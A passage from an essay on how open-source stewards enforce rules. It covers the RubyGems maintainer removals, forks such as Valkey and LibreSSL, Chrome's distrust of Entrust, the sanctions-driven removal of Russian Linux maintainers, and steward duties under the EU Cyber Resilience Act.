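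The chat channel, meant as a stopgap, then became the project's top decision-making body without clear rules. In 2023, its members moved to downgrade a talk at RustConf, the language's main conference, after inviting the speaker to give a keynote. The Rust Project's *On the RustConf keynote* (2023) blamed the way the chat made and communicated decisions. That June, Rust replaced both the core team and the chat with a Leadership Council of representatives from its main teams.

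In a reply to *A statement from members of the moderation team* on the NixOS forum, a user describes a rule in the Rust project that lets either the leaders or the moderators disband both groups. If that is right, moderators who cannot discipline a leader can still remove everyone in both groups, including themselves, and start again. This gives the leaders a reason to settle, but it is a drastic remedy for a single complaint.

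### RubyGems

At RubyGems, the steward, Ruby Central, and the people it wanted to remove could each shut the other out. RubyGems and Bundler are the tools that install Ruby packages. Volunteers had done most of the work on them, though Ruby Central paid several maintainers for some of their work. Brockmeier (2025) found in *The RubyGems.org takeover* that the agreement by which Ruby Central absorbed an earlier funding body did not give Ruby Central control of either tool. Ruby Central did have a good claim to run RubyGems.org, because it had helped pay for the site's hosting since the beginning.

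In the summer of 2025, Samuel Giddins left his full-time job at Ruby Central. André Arko had given up his advisory role there but still did paid on-call work. The two were building rv, a tool that might one day replace both RubyGems and Bundler, though Arko told Brockmeier they had both said clearly they would go on maintaining the existing projects. Ruby Central wanted to cut their access to the registry's servers. But some GitHub permissions also let their holders deploy code to those servers, so Ruby Central could not easily remove the two men's server access without also changing their GitHub permissions.

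Ruby Central had no written procedure for removing anyone. Ruby Central's *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) relied instead on a fiduciary duty to protect the supply of Ruby software. Its own incident report, compiled from GitHub's audit logs, gives this sequence:

- 10 September: at Haught's request, the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata removed Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde, as top-level administrators and added Haught. An hour later he reduced their rights further.
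- 14 September: Emde proposed governance rules under which existing owners would vote on removals.
- 16 September: Shibata restored the three men's access. In the meantime, Ruby Central had asked them not to remove Haught or him.
- 17 September: in a video call, four maintainers told Haught that no Ruby Central employee should keep administrative control.
- 18 September: the board voted to remove Arko's and Giddins's access, including their right to merge. Haught then removed four people.

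Haught meant only to lower the four people's permissions, but he did not know that GitHub treats removal from the top level as removal from everything below it. GitHub offers no undo, so each person had to accept an invitation to regain access. For more than five hours Haught could not send one, because he had not given himself the right permission. Another maintainer invited Emde back that night, and Shibata cancelled the invitation 14 minutes later.

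Ruby Central meant to remove two people but lost six. Ellen Dash, whom it removed the next morning, published an account calling the events a hostile takeover. Josef Šimánek kept his access but then gave it up in protest. David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor, declined to return. Nobody offered the six a way to appeal, and Ruby Central concedes that none of them received an adequate explanation.

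The two sides still disagree about the motive. Joel Drapper, a Ruby developer, cited an anonymous source in reporting that Shopify, a large company that uses Ruby, had pressed Ruby Central to take control. Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central board member, wrote that the organisation would have lost funding after a deadline. Ruby Central's executive director denied that any sponsor had made funding conditional on the removals. A former Shopify employee who had left after clashing with its chief executive also doubted the story. Brockmeier could not establish the motive.

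The security argument for removing maintainers is mixed. Removing them does nothing to prevent attacks like the recent one Ruby Central had publicised, in which strangers uploaded harmful packages. But Ruby Central also feared that someone would steal a maintainer's credentials, as happened elsewhere that month, and having fewer administrators reduces that risk. Arko responds that Ruby Central could have copied the code and secured its own version.

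Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) explains that staff deleted Arko's personal keys to the registry's servers on 18 September but did not change the shared password of the master account, which he knew. Within hours, someone used the password to log in, then changed it and reduced other users' rights. Ruby Central did not notice until 30 September, when Arko emailed to report that he still had access. Ruby Central treats the logins as unauthorised and found no sign of harm to users' data. Arko says he acted to defend a service he was still under contract to protect.

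According to Arko (2025), Ruby Central had also left him as owner of two GitHub organisations named after it and its predecessor. He could not hand over two other accounts that Ruby Central had asked for, because it had already disabled the email account he needed to transfer them.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. GitHub shows who holds which role only to people with access to the project, so one of the parties holds the audit log for the disputed days. Ruby Central admits several mistakes in its report, which makes the report more believable, but the report's author joined the organisation's open-source committee after the events.

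In October 2025 the team that develops the Ruby language took over both tools from Ruby Central, LWN reported. The removed maintainers offered to give up their claims, including one to the Bundler name, in return for a legal settlement. Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, says that Ruby Central never answered that offer and was still threatening to sue him in July 2026. He says that six of the registry's seven operators and all three members of the open-source committee have left. He also lists the RailsConf conference and a large sponsor, Sidekiq, as losses, but Ruby Central had ended the conference and lost the sponsor before it removed anyone.

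The registry kept running after the removals, and none of the six maintainers got their access back. However, Ruby Central gave up the two tools within a month, and the removed maintainers now run gem.coop, a rival server.

### Apache, DataStax and Cassandra

Removing a person does not work against a company that pays many of a project's developers. Cassandra, a database that spreads data over many machines, belongs to the Apache Software Foundation. DataStax sold products based on Cassandra and employed many of its developers, including Jonathan Ellis, who chaired the project's management committee.

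Apache expects its projects to be independent of any one company. The board applied this principle in August 2016, when it recorded its "continuing concern" that the committee was not acting independently and that one company had undue influence, according to the minutes in the Apache Software Foundation's *Cassandra*. The committee asked for specific steps, and a director drew up ten. They included separating DataStax's websites from the project's, bringing DataStax's conference and its programme for expert users into line with Apache's trademark rules, and moving discussions out of private channels. Some outside developers defended DataStax's committee members as helpful even to a project that competed with a DataStax product.

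The committee reported back in September with most of the list done. Ellis had resigned as chair, and the committee had chosen Nate McCall to replace him and added four members. Nobody lost commit rights. The board had issued instructions rather than a penalty, so there was nothing to appeal. The board had leverage because it appoints the chair and the foundation owns the Cassandra name, so DataStax could not have taken the official project with it if it had left.

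But Apache could not make DataStax keep paying for the work. By November the company had moved much of its effort to internal projects, though many of its staff stayed involved. McCall reported in February 2017 that development was slower than he would like and that the project was still recovering from "the pull out of a large commercial vendor". The minutes do not show that the board's pressure caused the withdrawal, and companies also withdraw for commercial reasons. In August 2017 the committee expected version 4.0 within months, but it came out in July 2021.

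The project's number of committers recovered before its pace of work did. It had 36 committers in September 2016, 50 by the middle of 2018 and 82 by August 2024. In May 2026 its committee reported no particular threat to the project's future. DataStax, now part of IBM, has also given the foundation the software that connects programs written in Python, C++, C# and JavaScript to the database.

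## Forks, and what a fork cannot take with it

The maintainers whom Ruby Central removed were able to start a rival server without its permission. Any contributor who dislikes a new rule can likewise leave with a copy of the code, so a steward's sanctions can take away only what the official project has and a copy lacks.

### The threat of leaving

In "Social and Political Infrastructure," a chapter of his handbook on running projects, *Producing Open Source Software*, Karl Fogel compares the leader of an open project to a ruler whose subjects can copy her entire territory and move to the copy. Such a ruler has to govern more carefully than one whose subjects cannot leave. Fogel thinks the possibility of a fork has more influence than actual forks, which are rare. A fork is usually bad for everyone, so people become more willing to compromise as one becomes more likely, and even a "benevolent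 dictator" normally gives way before the developers leave.

*Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (Nyman and Lindman, 2013) treats the ability to fork as a protection against bad stewards. One danger it discusses is "hijacking", in which a company tries to turn a shared program into its private property. When Sun Microsystems and then Oracle acquired the database MySQL, its original developer, Michael Widenius, feared for its openness and started a fork called MariaDB. In 2010, long-term contributors to the office software OpenOffice, unhappy with its governance, left to found LibreOffice.

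The right to fork also protects a contributor who leaves to avoid a good rule. An open-source licence permits a fork whether the steward has betrayed the project or insisted on tests. A steward who expects several important developers to leave over a strict testing rule may weaken the rule or never propose it, and outsiders may never find out. The threat of a fork also protects developers better than users, because developers have the skill to make a copy worth using. Yet users suffer most of the harm when the code is unsafe.

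A fork that escapes a rule still needs developers and users. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) quotes the software writer David Wheeler, who likened a fork to a "vote of no confidence" in a parliament because its founders ask other developers to abandon the current leaders. Contributors who leave because they don't want to write tests must recruit developers who feel the same way and users who don't mind. The rule still holds in the official version. Fogel suggests in *Forks* that a project's biggest complainer solves a problem for everyone else by leaving with a few disgruntled allies. If few users follow them, the steward has lost a rule-breaker and those who stay are as safe as before.

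### How forks turn out

GitHub calls every personal copy of a repository a fork, including the copies that people make to prepare a pull request. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, looked for independent forks among the 47 million copies on GitHub in June 2019. They kept copies that showed signs of separate development, such as a new name, pull requests from other people or more than a year of their own changes. They then dropped those with fewer than three stars, along with course homework and document collections, which left 15,306 forks. They checked 300 of these by hand, and 14 did not appear to be independent forks.

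The fork outlived an active original in 47.6% of cases. In another 43.6%, the fork stopped without outliving the original, or failed to revive a project that was already dead. Zhou and colleagues report that both sides stayed active for a long time in 8.8% of cases, but that includes 576 forks of projects that had already stopped and never restarted. Without those, the share is about 5%.

Well-known projects do better after a fork. Robles and González-Barahona followed 220 forks that Wikipedia mentioned in 2011, in a 2012 study summarised by Zhou and colleagues. Both sides continued in 43.6% of cases, the fork died in 29.8% and the original died in 13.8%. A famous program may have enough developers and users for two versions, and Wikipedia probably omits many forks that failed quickly. The steward of a project as large as Linux should give this older study more weight than the GitHub sample,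 which is full of tiny projects, where the original may have ended when one person lost interest.

Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 18 maintainers, 7% of those invited. More than half described copying a project to contribute to it. They began developing their copies separately after the project's maintainers did not reply or rejected their changes, usually as outside the project's scope. One team waited two months for a response, which came only after other people had become interested in its fork. A steward who readily refuses changes may therefore cause unplanned forks.

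After the split, the two sides seldom share work. Only about 16% of the forks on GitHub ever exchanged changes with the original, although many maintainers said they wanted to. This is bad for safety whichever side has the better rules, because a fix on one side may not reach the other. Marlin, a program that runs 3D printers, fixed one bug two years after its fork Ultimaker did.

### Five forks

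| Fork | Original project | Started | Reason its founders gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | OpenSSL | 2014 | To clean up the code and make it more secure |
| BoringSSL | OpenSSL | 2014 | To make Google's own changes easier to manage |
| OpenTofu | Terraform, which sets up servers and networks | August 2023 | HashiCorp had dropped the open-source licence |
| Valkey | Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory | March 2024 | The Redis company had dropped the open-source licence |
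| XLibre | X.Org Server, which draws windows on many Linux desktops | June 2025 | X.Org had stagnated and resisted change |

None of these founders said they were leaving to escape a safety rule, and LibreSSL's founders wanted stricter practices than OpenSSL had at the time. The five cases therefore cannot show how a fork started to escape a good rule would fare, but they do show what a fork needs to last.

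Developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, started LibreSSL after Heartbleed. They still maintain it and released version 4.3.2 in May 2026. Linuxiac's *LibreSSL 4.0 Debuts with Enhanced Security and Bug Fixes* lists it as the default on OpenBSD and DragonFly BSD, and in the Windows version of OpenSSH, a remote login program. LibreSSL's team is small. Packt's *Comparing OpenSSL with LibreSSL* counts about 1,500 patches from 36 developers between the end of 2018 and early 2021, compared with more than 5,000 from 276 developers at OpenSSL.

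LibreSSL fared badly in Linux distributions. Alpine returned to OpenSSL in January 2019, and Gentoo later stopped supporting LibreSSL. Corbet (2021), in *LibreSSL languishes on Linux*, doubted that it would ever catch on there. Void Linux had adopted it for security reasons, but Void Linux's *Switching back to OpenSSL* (2021) explains why the team gave it up. Most programmers write for OpenSSL, so Void's volunteers had to patch other people's programs to work with LibreSSL, and a mistake in a patch could create a security hole. They believed they had avoided such mistakes, but only with a lot of effort. Whenever another distribution dropped LibreSSL, fewer people remained to share the work.

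OpenSSL had meanwhile improved. Hanno Böck, who thought he was the first person to build Gentoo with LibreSSL, supported ending Gentoo's support for it. In *Discontinuing LibreSSL support?* (2020), he argued that OpenSSL had since done nearly everything LibreSSL originally stood for, such as adopting a consistent coding style and removing dead code. Competition from the fork may have helped, but the money and staff OpenSSL gained after Heartbleed could explain the clean-up on their own.

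BoringSSL needed much less from other people. Google had used OpenSSL with its own patches for years, and by 2014 it had more than 70 of them to maintain across Android, Chrome and other products. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, explains in his blog post *BoringSSL* (ImperialViolet, 2014) that many of the patches were too experimental for OpenSSL or clashed with its promise to keep its interfaces stable. Google therefore began keeping its own version and importing OpenSSL's changes into it. Langley said that Google did not aim to replace OpenSSL and would keep sending it bug fixes. Google still advises other developers on its *BoringSSL* page not to depend on the library, because its interfaces may change at any time. Google includes copies of BoringSSL in its own products, so it doesn't need to persuade a distribution to adopt it.

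Valkey and OpenTofu both began when a company stopped using an open-source licence, but they affected the original projects very differently. Foster counted commits only from people who had made at least five. In the year before Redis changed its licence, twelve outsiders made 54% of its commits and six Redis employees made 28%. In the six months afterwards, no outsider made as many as five commits. Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten organisations in its first six months, and 18 of them had previously worked on Redis.

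HashiCorp risked losing users when it changed Terraform's licence, but it lost almost no developers, because its employees had written 93% of the lines added in the previous year. OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors came from 11 organisations, and none had worked on Terraform before. More than half of the lines they added came from one company, Spacelift.

Both forks started under the Linux Foundation, and several companies paid people to work on them. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year, whereas most forks decline soon after they start. Valkey usually had more active contributors too, but typically by fewer than ten. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and one of Valkey's main backers, reports a wider gap, with over 225 contributors and 1,500 pull requests since the fork, nearly double the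 pace at Redis. RedMonk's comparison better reflects the present state of the projects, because AWS's totals since 2024 include the initial surge.

A little over a year after dropping its open-source licence, Redis adopted another, the AGPL, which requires people who offer a modified version over a network to share their changes. RedMonk does not say that Valkey caused this, but losing every regular outside contributor would have given the company a good reason to make the change. This is the clearest of the five cases in which a fork may have restrained a steward.

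XLibre has a single founder, Enrico Weigelt, and a much less certain future. In a June 2025 mailing-list message, *New fork of X.org xserver*, Weigelt wrote that he had tried to work with the X.Org team and accused Red Hat of capturing the project. According to XLibre's website, freedesktop.org, which hosts X.Org's development, removed his account, repositories, proposed changes and issue trackers after journalists reported the planned fork. Both accounts come from XLibre's side of the dispute.

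*XLibre Marks Its First Anniversary With Stable 25.1 Xserver Release* (Borisov, 2026) gives the project's own figures for its first year of more than 50 contributors, 3,600 commits and 30 releases. Eleven distributions use XLibre as their default X server, including Artix Linux and OpenMandriva. For Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and Arch Linux, volunteers outside those projects provide packages, which users have to find and install themselves. XLibre still takes security fixes from X.Org.

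Weigelt likened his position to the founding of X.Org, which began in 2004 as a fork of XFree86 after a licence change. But the companies and developers who worked on XFree86 soon backed X.Org, and development of XFree86 stopped. The largest distributions have not adopted XLibre.

### What stays with the steward

A fork's founders usually have to give up the project's name. According to Fogel, an organisation that holds the trademark can settle which version is the original, and people rarely fight over this because they know who would win. Valkey's founders gave their new name the same kind of owner, and its name and logo are trademarks of LF Projects, a company within the Linux Foundation. Small projects are less strict about names, and only about 36% of the forks that Zhou and colleagues found had changed theirs.

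A project's name matters less once distributors have switched to a fork. In the 1990s, Cygnus Software disagreed with the official maintainers of GCC, a widely used compiler, and started a fork called EGCS that accepted patches faster. Some major distributors made EGCS their default. The GCC maintainers could have kept the name, but everyone would have switched to a compiler with a different name, so they adopted the EGCS code as the official GCC.

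Signing keys and package names are harder to work around because software checks them automatically. Many systems install an update only if the right key has signed it, so a fork's founders cannot send their version to the original's users as an update. Someone who installs a package by name from a site like RubyGems.org gets whatever the owners of that name have published. A fork needs a new name, and developers whose programs depend on the old package have to change their code to use the fork. Fogel's handbook, *Producing Open Source Software* (2022), advises new projects to own their name in the important namespaces, including registries of this kind.

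A place in a distribution can matter more than either, since most people use whatever their system installs. Void's volunteers dropped LibreSSL because supporting it took too much work. Valkey had an easier start because it began as a copy of Redis 7.2.4, so programs written for Redis needed little or no change. Linux Foundation's *Valkey Welcomes New Partners Amid Growing Momentum* reports that Fedora 41 and Alpine were already moving their users to Valkey. Distributors choose which version to ship, so a steward who relies on default status needs them to agree that the official version is still better.

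A fork also can't count on taking the project's developers with it. Fogel warns that developers with the same employer are unlikely to join a fork that the employer opposes, even if they privately support it. An employer can just as easily keep a team together against the steward, and this influence explains much of the difference between Redis and Terraform. HashiCorp employed nearly everyone who worked on Terraform, and they stayed. The outside contributors to Redis worked for Amazon, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies, which backed the fork.

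Some users also need approvals that apply only to a particular version. US government agencies, for example, require cryptographic software to pass validation under the FIPS 140-3 standard, and a validation covers only the module a laboratory tested. OpenSSL Corporation (2026) lists continued validation work among its plans for the year. A fork's backers would have to pay for their own tests, which Google could afford far more easily than a group of volunteers.

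Hardware makers can be just as hard to replace. XLibre supports several generations of NVIDIA's graphics drivers, but NVIDIA keeps their source code closed. If a future driver stopped working with XLibre, the fork's developers could change only XLibre's code.

These assets let a steward enforce rules on contributors who need the official project, as long as the rules are easier to follow than the assets are to replace. Suppose a company contributes code to a library and the steward starts requiring a test with every repair. The company will probably write the tests, because a fork would need a new name, new keys, its own reviewers and distributors willing to switch. The Redis licence threatened the business of companies that sold Redis as a service, so a fork was cheaper for them than staying. A rule that threatens a large contributor's income may therefore drive it away.

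### Browser root programmes

Browser makers have used this kind of control more forcefully than any of the stewards above. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to verify that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not to an attacker in between. It relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to the bank. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that claim and signs the certificate, and website owners often pay for this service.

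Each major browser or operating system has a root store, a list of the certificate authorities it trusts. If a website's certificate does not trace back to an authority on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning, and most visitors leave. An unlisted authority therefore has little to sell to public websites. Root programmes are the teams and rules that decide who gets onto the list. Mozilla runs one for Firefox and Google runs one for Chrome.

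The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, agrees on minimum requirements for issuing certificates. Each browser maker adds its own policy and decides alone whether to keep trusting an authority. Google's policy requires each authority to bring Chrome's users more value than risk. DigiCert (2024), itself an authority, says browser makers expect an authority that makes a mistake to explain what happened, revoke the faulty certificates and help others learn from it. Mozilla discusses many such cases on a public mailing list, where competitors and independent researchers can question the authority.

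Entrust was one of the established certificate authorities. In the spring of 2024, Mozilla published a list of Entrust's recent compliance failures and asked the company to explain how it would improve. On 27 June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress after incidents Entrust had disclosed.

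According to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers the same day that the events had "no security implications". Google's announcement did not describe an attack or a forged certificate either. Google punished Entrust for how it worked, and open-source stewards have trouble enforcing norms of that sort on AI use. Browser makers can enforce them because certificate authorities have to disclose their failures, and public logs of the certificates they issue let outsiders look for errors too.

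Google moved the cutoff from the end of October to 11 November to match the release of Chrome 131. Certificates from before the cutoff kept working until they expired, so websites had time to find another supplier. Chrome used the timestamps added by public logs to tell old certificates from new ones. Entrust did not control the logs, so it could not evade the cutoff by backdating certificates. Google also gave administrators a setting to simulate the change in advance.

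The decision changed only the default. A company that used Entrust certificates on its internal network could set its own computers to keep trusting them. Chrome on iPhones was not affected, because Apple's policies do not let Google use its own list there. But Apple and Mozilla made similar decisions, with cutoffs of 15 and 30 November respectively, according to DigiCert. In January 2025, Entrust's competitor Sectigo announced that it had acquired Entrust's public certificate business.

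Chromium's licence allowed Entrust to make its own browser from the code and put itself back on the list of trusted certificate authorities. But the fork would not have come with Chrome's users, so it would have been useless to Entrust's customers, who were paying for certificates that worked in the browsers their visitors already had.

The root programmes also have advantages that most stewards lack. Certificate authorities are outside suppliers whose product depends on the browser, whereas many contributors do not need the project they contribute to. Google could do without Entrust because many other authorities offered the same service, but Linux had no replacement for Kent Overstreet when it dropped bcachefs.

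The contributors most like Entrust are companies that need something only the steward can give them. A chip maker that wants its hardware to work on every new Linux machine has a strong reason to get its driver into the official kernel, and so to accept the maintainers' rules. A cloud company may not need anything from the steward, because it can run its own fork and offer it directly to its customers, just as anyone who downloads an open-weight AI model can alter it and serve the altered copy. When Amazon's developers left Redis, they took their knowledge of the code with them, and Amazon already had customers it could offer Valkey to.

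## When law sets the rule: sanctions and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A company that dislikes a steward's rule can fork the code, but it must still obey the law. US sanctions carry heavy penalties, and in October 2024 they led the Linux kernel's developers to remove about a dozen Russians as maintainers within days. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, gives security duties to the organisations that support open-source projects but exempts them from fines.

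### The removal of the Russian maintainers

On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman deleted a group of Russian developers from the kernel's MAINTAINERS file. The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* names 11 of them, while *Linux*, a report from the German technology news site heise, gives the number as 12. In the patch description, Kroah-Hartman said only that the entries had to be removed "due to various compliance requirements" and that the developers could return "if sufficient documentation is provided". No other developer reviewed the change, which reached Torvalds two days later among other updates.

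Geert Uytterhoeven, another kernel developer, called this "very vague". He asked what the requirements were and what documentation would be enough, and he feared that the precedent would invite abuse. Kroah-Hartman answered one contributor's question privately and suggested that the contributor ask their company's lawyers.

Torvalds refused to revert the change, blamed much of the protest on Russian trolls, and told anyone who was puzzled to read the news about sanctions. He wrote that he was not a lawyer and would not repeat what lawyers had told the maintainers. According to heise, Konstantin Ryabitsev, who administers the kernel.org servers, wrote that the people removed had worked for companies on the US and EU sanctions lists, and that these companies had links to the Russian military.

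A day after Torvalds's message, the kernel maintainer James Bottomley got clearance to publish the legal advice, which It's FOSS quotes. It said that people "cannot be in the MAINTAINERS file" if their employer is on a sanctions list of OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, is subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or is owned or controlled by a listed company.

The test therefore depended on a person's employer, but outsiders could not check whether Kroah-Hartman had applied it correctly. Of the 11 developers The Insider names, five had email addresses at Russian companies, including a subsidiary of the state-owned Sberbank. Four used public email services such as Gmail, and one used Moscow State University's domain. Their employers may well have been under sanctions, but the patch included no individual explanations.

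The developers lost formal responsibility for their parts of the kernel, though their drivers stayed in it. With their addresses gone from the file, they would also have stopped receiving many of the patches to their old code. A developer familiar with the case told The Insider that they could still propose changes, although heise thought this was unclear. Nikita Shubin, a Russian developer who was not on the list, complained that the project had not even moved the removed developers' names to its credits file.

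*On Linux MAINTAINERS file removal of Russian developers*, a blog post by a former kernel developer, objects to both the principle of the removals and the way they were carried out. It argues that kernel developers work together as individuals, so their employers should not matter, and that a patch removing someone personally under sanctions should have cited the sanctions list. It adds that if the law left no choice, the project could at least have included a note regretting the removals. If their lawyers were right about the law, the kernel developers could not have ignored employers, but the complaint about how they carried out the removals is harder to answer. The advice Bottomley published was one sentence long, and including it in the patch would have answered most of Uytterhoeven's questions.

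The patch left open the possibility that the developers could return, and The Insider's source knew of no rule against reinstating them. But in mid-December, the LWN reader geert (2024) was still waiting, in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*, for a statement from the Linux Foundation's lawyers, a written procedure, and a public apology to the people geert believed had been removed by mistake. None of these accounts reports a reinstatement, and it is unclear whether anyone has returned.

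### Why the project acted so quickly

Banning Kent Overstreet for a single release cycle took a committee ruling and a vote, but removing the Russian maintainers took only one patch and Torvalds's agreement. Part of the reason is that a maintainer's title is listed in a file and is easy to remove. Checking whether sanctions applied to someone's employer was also simpler than judging their behaviour, at least when the employer was known.

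The main reason is probably that the people able to enforce the sanctions risked punishment themselves if they did nothing. When a maintainer breaks a project's own rule, the steward can ignore it with little personal risk. US sanctions work on strict liability, so people can break them without knowing it, and the penalties include large civil fines and criminal punishment. According to the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), the rules generally bind US citizens and US organisations, wherever they are. Kroah-Hartman works for the foundation, which is based in the United States.

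The decision may have taken longer than the patch suggests. According to geert, someone had apparently presented the reasons at the Maintainers Summit in Vienna about a month before the removal. Only invited developers could attend, so everyone else first learned of the decision from the patch.

### Reviewing a patch from a sanctioned company

The Linux Foundation published fuller advice in January 2025, three months after the removals. It covers ordinary contributors as well as maintainers, and it divides code review in a way that projects would not choose on their own.

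Most US sanctions exempt "informational materials", which appear to include published source code. A maintainer can therefore generally take an unsolicited patch from a developer at a sanctioned company, judge it, improve it and merge it. But helping the developer diagnose the problem or improve the patch could count as a service to the company, which the sanctions forbid. The foundation advises keeping communication one-way. In the earlier example, the maintainer could merge Ana's patch but could not send it back and ask for a test. The maintainer would have to write the test, merge the patch without one or drop the patch.

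Under the advice, a project also should not accept a driver that makes a sanctioned company's processor work, even if the company pays a developer in another country to submit it. The project also should not sign a contributor licence agreement with a sanctioned company, which is a contract some projects require from contributors.

Detection is as weak here as it was for AI use. Anyone can search OFAC's main list, but it is incomplete because sanctions also cover companies that listed parties own at least half of, directly or through other companies. The foundation says that projects often block a developer's patch and then receive nearly the same patch from another address. It advises treating the second patch like the first, but a maintainer who never saw the first would have no reason to suspect the second. The rule works best on people who, like maintainers, have put their real name and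 employer in a public file.

OFAC has not issued clear guidance on how its sanctions apply to open-source work, so the foundation's advice rests on its lawyers' interpretation. Because liability is strict and the law's limits are unclear, a cautious steward will exclude some people the law would have allowed to take part. Those people have no obvious way to challenge the decision within the project, because the maintainers can point to a law they do not control.

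### Who counts as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who market a product under their own name. Many important open-source programs have no manufacturer in this sense, because nobody makes money from supplying them. The Act therefore creates a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward".

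The Act defines a steward as a "legal person", meaning an organisation rather than a human being, that is not the software's manufacturer. The steward's purpose must include "systematically providing support on a sustained basis" for the development of specific open-source software intended for commercial use, for example as a component in other companies' products. The steward must also ensure that software's viability. Support includes hosting the code, running the tools developers use, and governing or steering the project.

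The legal steward is therefore often not the person with the final say over the code. Torvalds decides what goes into Linux, but he cannot be a steward under the Act because he is an individual. The Linux Foundation probably can, although it does not decide which patches go in. A volunteer group with no legal organisation behind it has no steward under the Act, however important its software is.

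According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance, a company that offers both a free and a paid version of its open-source program is the manufacturer of the paid version and has a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who publishes only a free version has no duties.

### What Article 24 requires

Article 24 of the Act gives stewards three duties:

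- They must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and good handling of vulnerabilities, including voluntary reporting by developers.
- They must cooperate, when asked, with the national authorities that police the market, and give them the policy on a reasoned request.
- They must report certain security problems to the authorities, to the extent that they are involved in development or provide the systems that developers use.

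The reporting duty depends on what the organisation does, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) explains in its guide for stewards. A foundation that only manages a project's governance and events has no reporting duty. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents that affect them. One that supplies engineers must also report any vulnerability in the software that it knows attackers are exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

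Most of the Act's requirements for manufacturers don't apply to stewards. A steward doesn't have to release software free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates for a set period, list the software's components or prove that the software meets the Act's technical requirements. Stewards also may not use the CE mark, the label manufacturers use to declare that a product complies with EU rules.

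The Act also exempts stewards from its administrative fines for "any infringement", while manufacturers risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority that finds a steward in breach must still require it to correct the problem, but can't fine it under the Act for failing to do so. Under sanctions law, by contrast, a maintainer could face a penalty for a single exchange of emails.

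### Dates and the Commission's guidance

The Act entered into force in December 2024, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. OpenSSF says stewards' reporting duty starts in December 2027, because it comes from Article 24, which does not apply until then. It adds that the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, have confirmed this reading. Stewards therefore have no binding duties under the Act yet, and there is no evidence of how authorities will treat a steward that neglects its duties.

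The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, after consulting on a draft in March. The guidance contains 67 practical examples and does not change the Act's duties or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). It is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are likely to follow it.

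The Cyber Resilience Act makes open-source software the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Orrick reports that people who contribute code without controlling releases, plans or governance are not responsible for the software. OpenSSF adds that technical access to the repository does not by itself make someone responsible. A committer who regularly merges other people's patches may therefore have no duties under the Act.

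### Does the Act give stewards power over contributors?

Article 24 gives a steward no right to demand anything from a contributor. The steward owes all the article's duties to the authorities or the public. The Act's preamble states that the regulation does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source software that is not under their responsibility, and the European Commission repeats this in its summary. A contributor who ignores the steward's security policy therefore does not break the Act.

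The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to "put in place and enforce" a policy on how people disclose vulnerabilities. It requires stewards to put a policy in place and document it, but not to enforce it. The Act describes the purpose of the stewards' policy with the verbs "foster" and "promote".

Suppose a foundation adopts a policy that maintainers should answer vulnerability reports within two weeks, and one maintainer never does. The foundation can use whatever powers it already has, such as withdrawing money, servers or the project's name. If it has none of these powers, or doesn't want to lose the maintainer, the Act gives it no others. An authority could ask to see the policy and require the foundation to improve it, but couldn't use the Act to make the maintainer reply.

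In an Eclipse Foundation blog post, *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Rybczynska (2025) argues that the Act assumes a steward imposes policies on a project, whereas many projects write their own security policies and the steward provides coordination and servers. If that is right, the Act makes the steward answerable for a policy that other people write and carry out. The exemption from fines makes this tolerable for foundations, but it also weakens their reason to press maintainers to comply.

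The Act may still help stewards indirectly. A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must check the component with due care, for instance by looking at its history of security updates and public databases of known vulnerabilities. If it finds a vulnerability, it must tell the component's maintainers. Manufacturers can face fines, so they have a reason to prefer projects with a good security record and perhaps to pay for security work. Many also employ contributors and can order them to follow a project's security policy.

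The Linux Foundation is already passing the Act's duties on to the projects it hosts. Its guidance advises them to adopt and follow a written security policy and to notify authorities of exploited vulnerabilities. A project that depends on the foundation for servers and legal help has good reason to follow this guidance, but that dependence predates the Act.

The Commission can also create voluntary attestation programmes in which developers, users or others have a project's security assessed. A project that wanted an attestation would have a new reason to insist on tests and reviews. OpenSSF opposes having stewards issue attestations, because this would move responsibility from manufacturers to non-profits. Its position protects foundations like its own, but it also matches how the Act divides duties.

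### Open models under the EU AI Act

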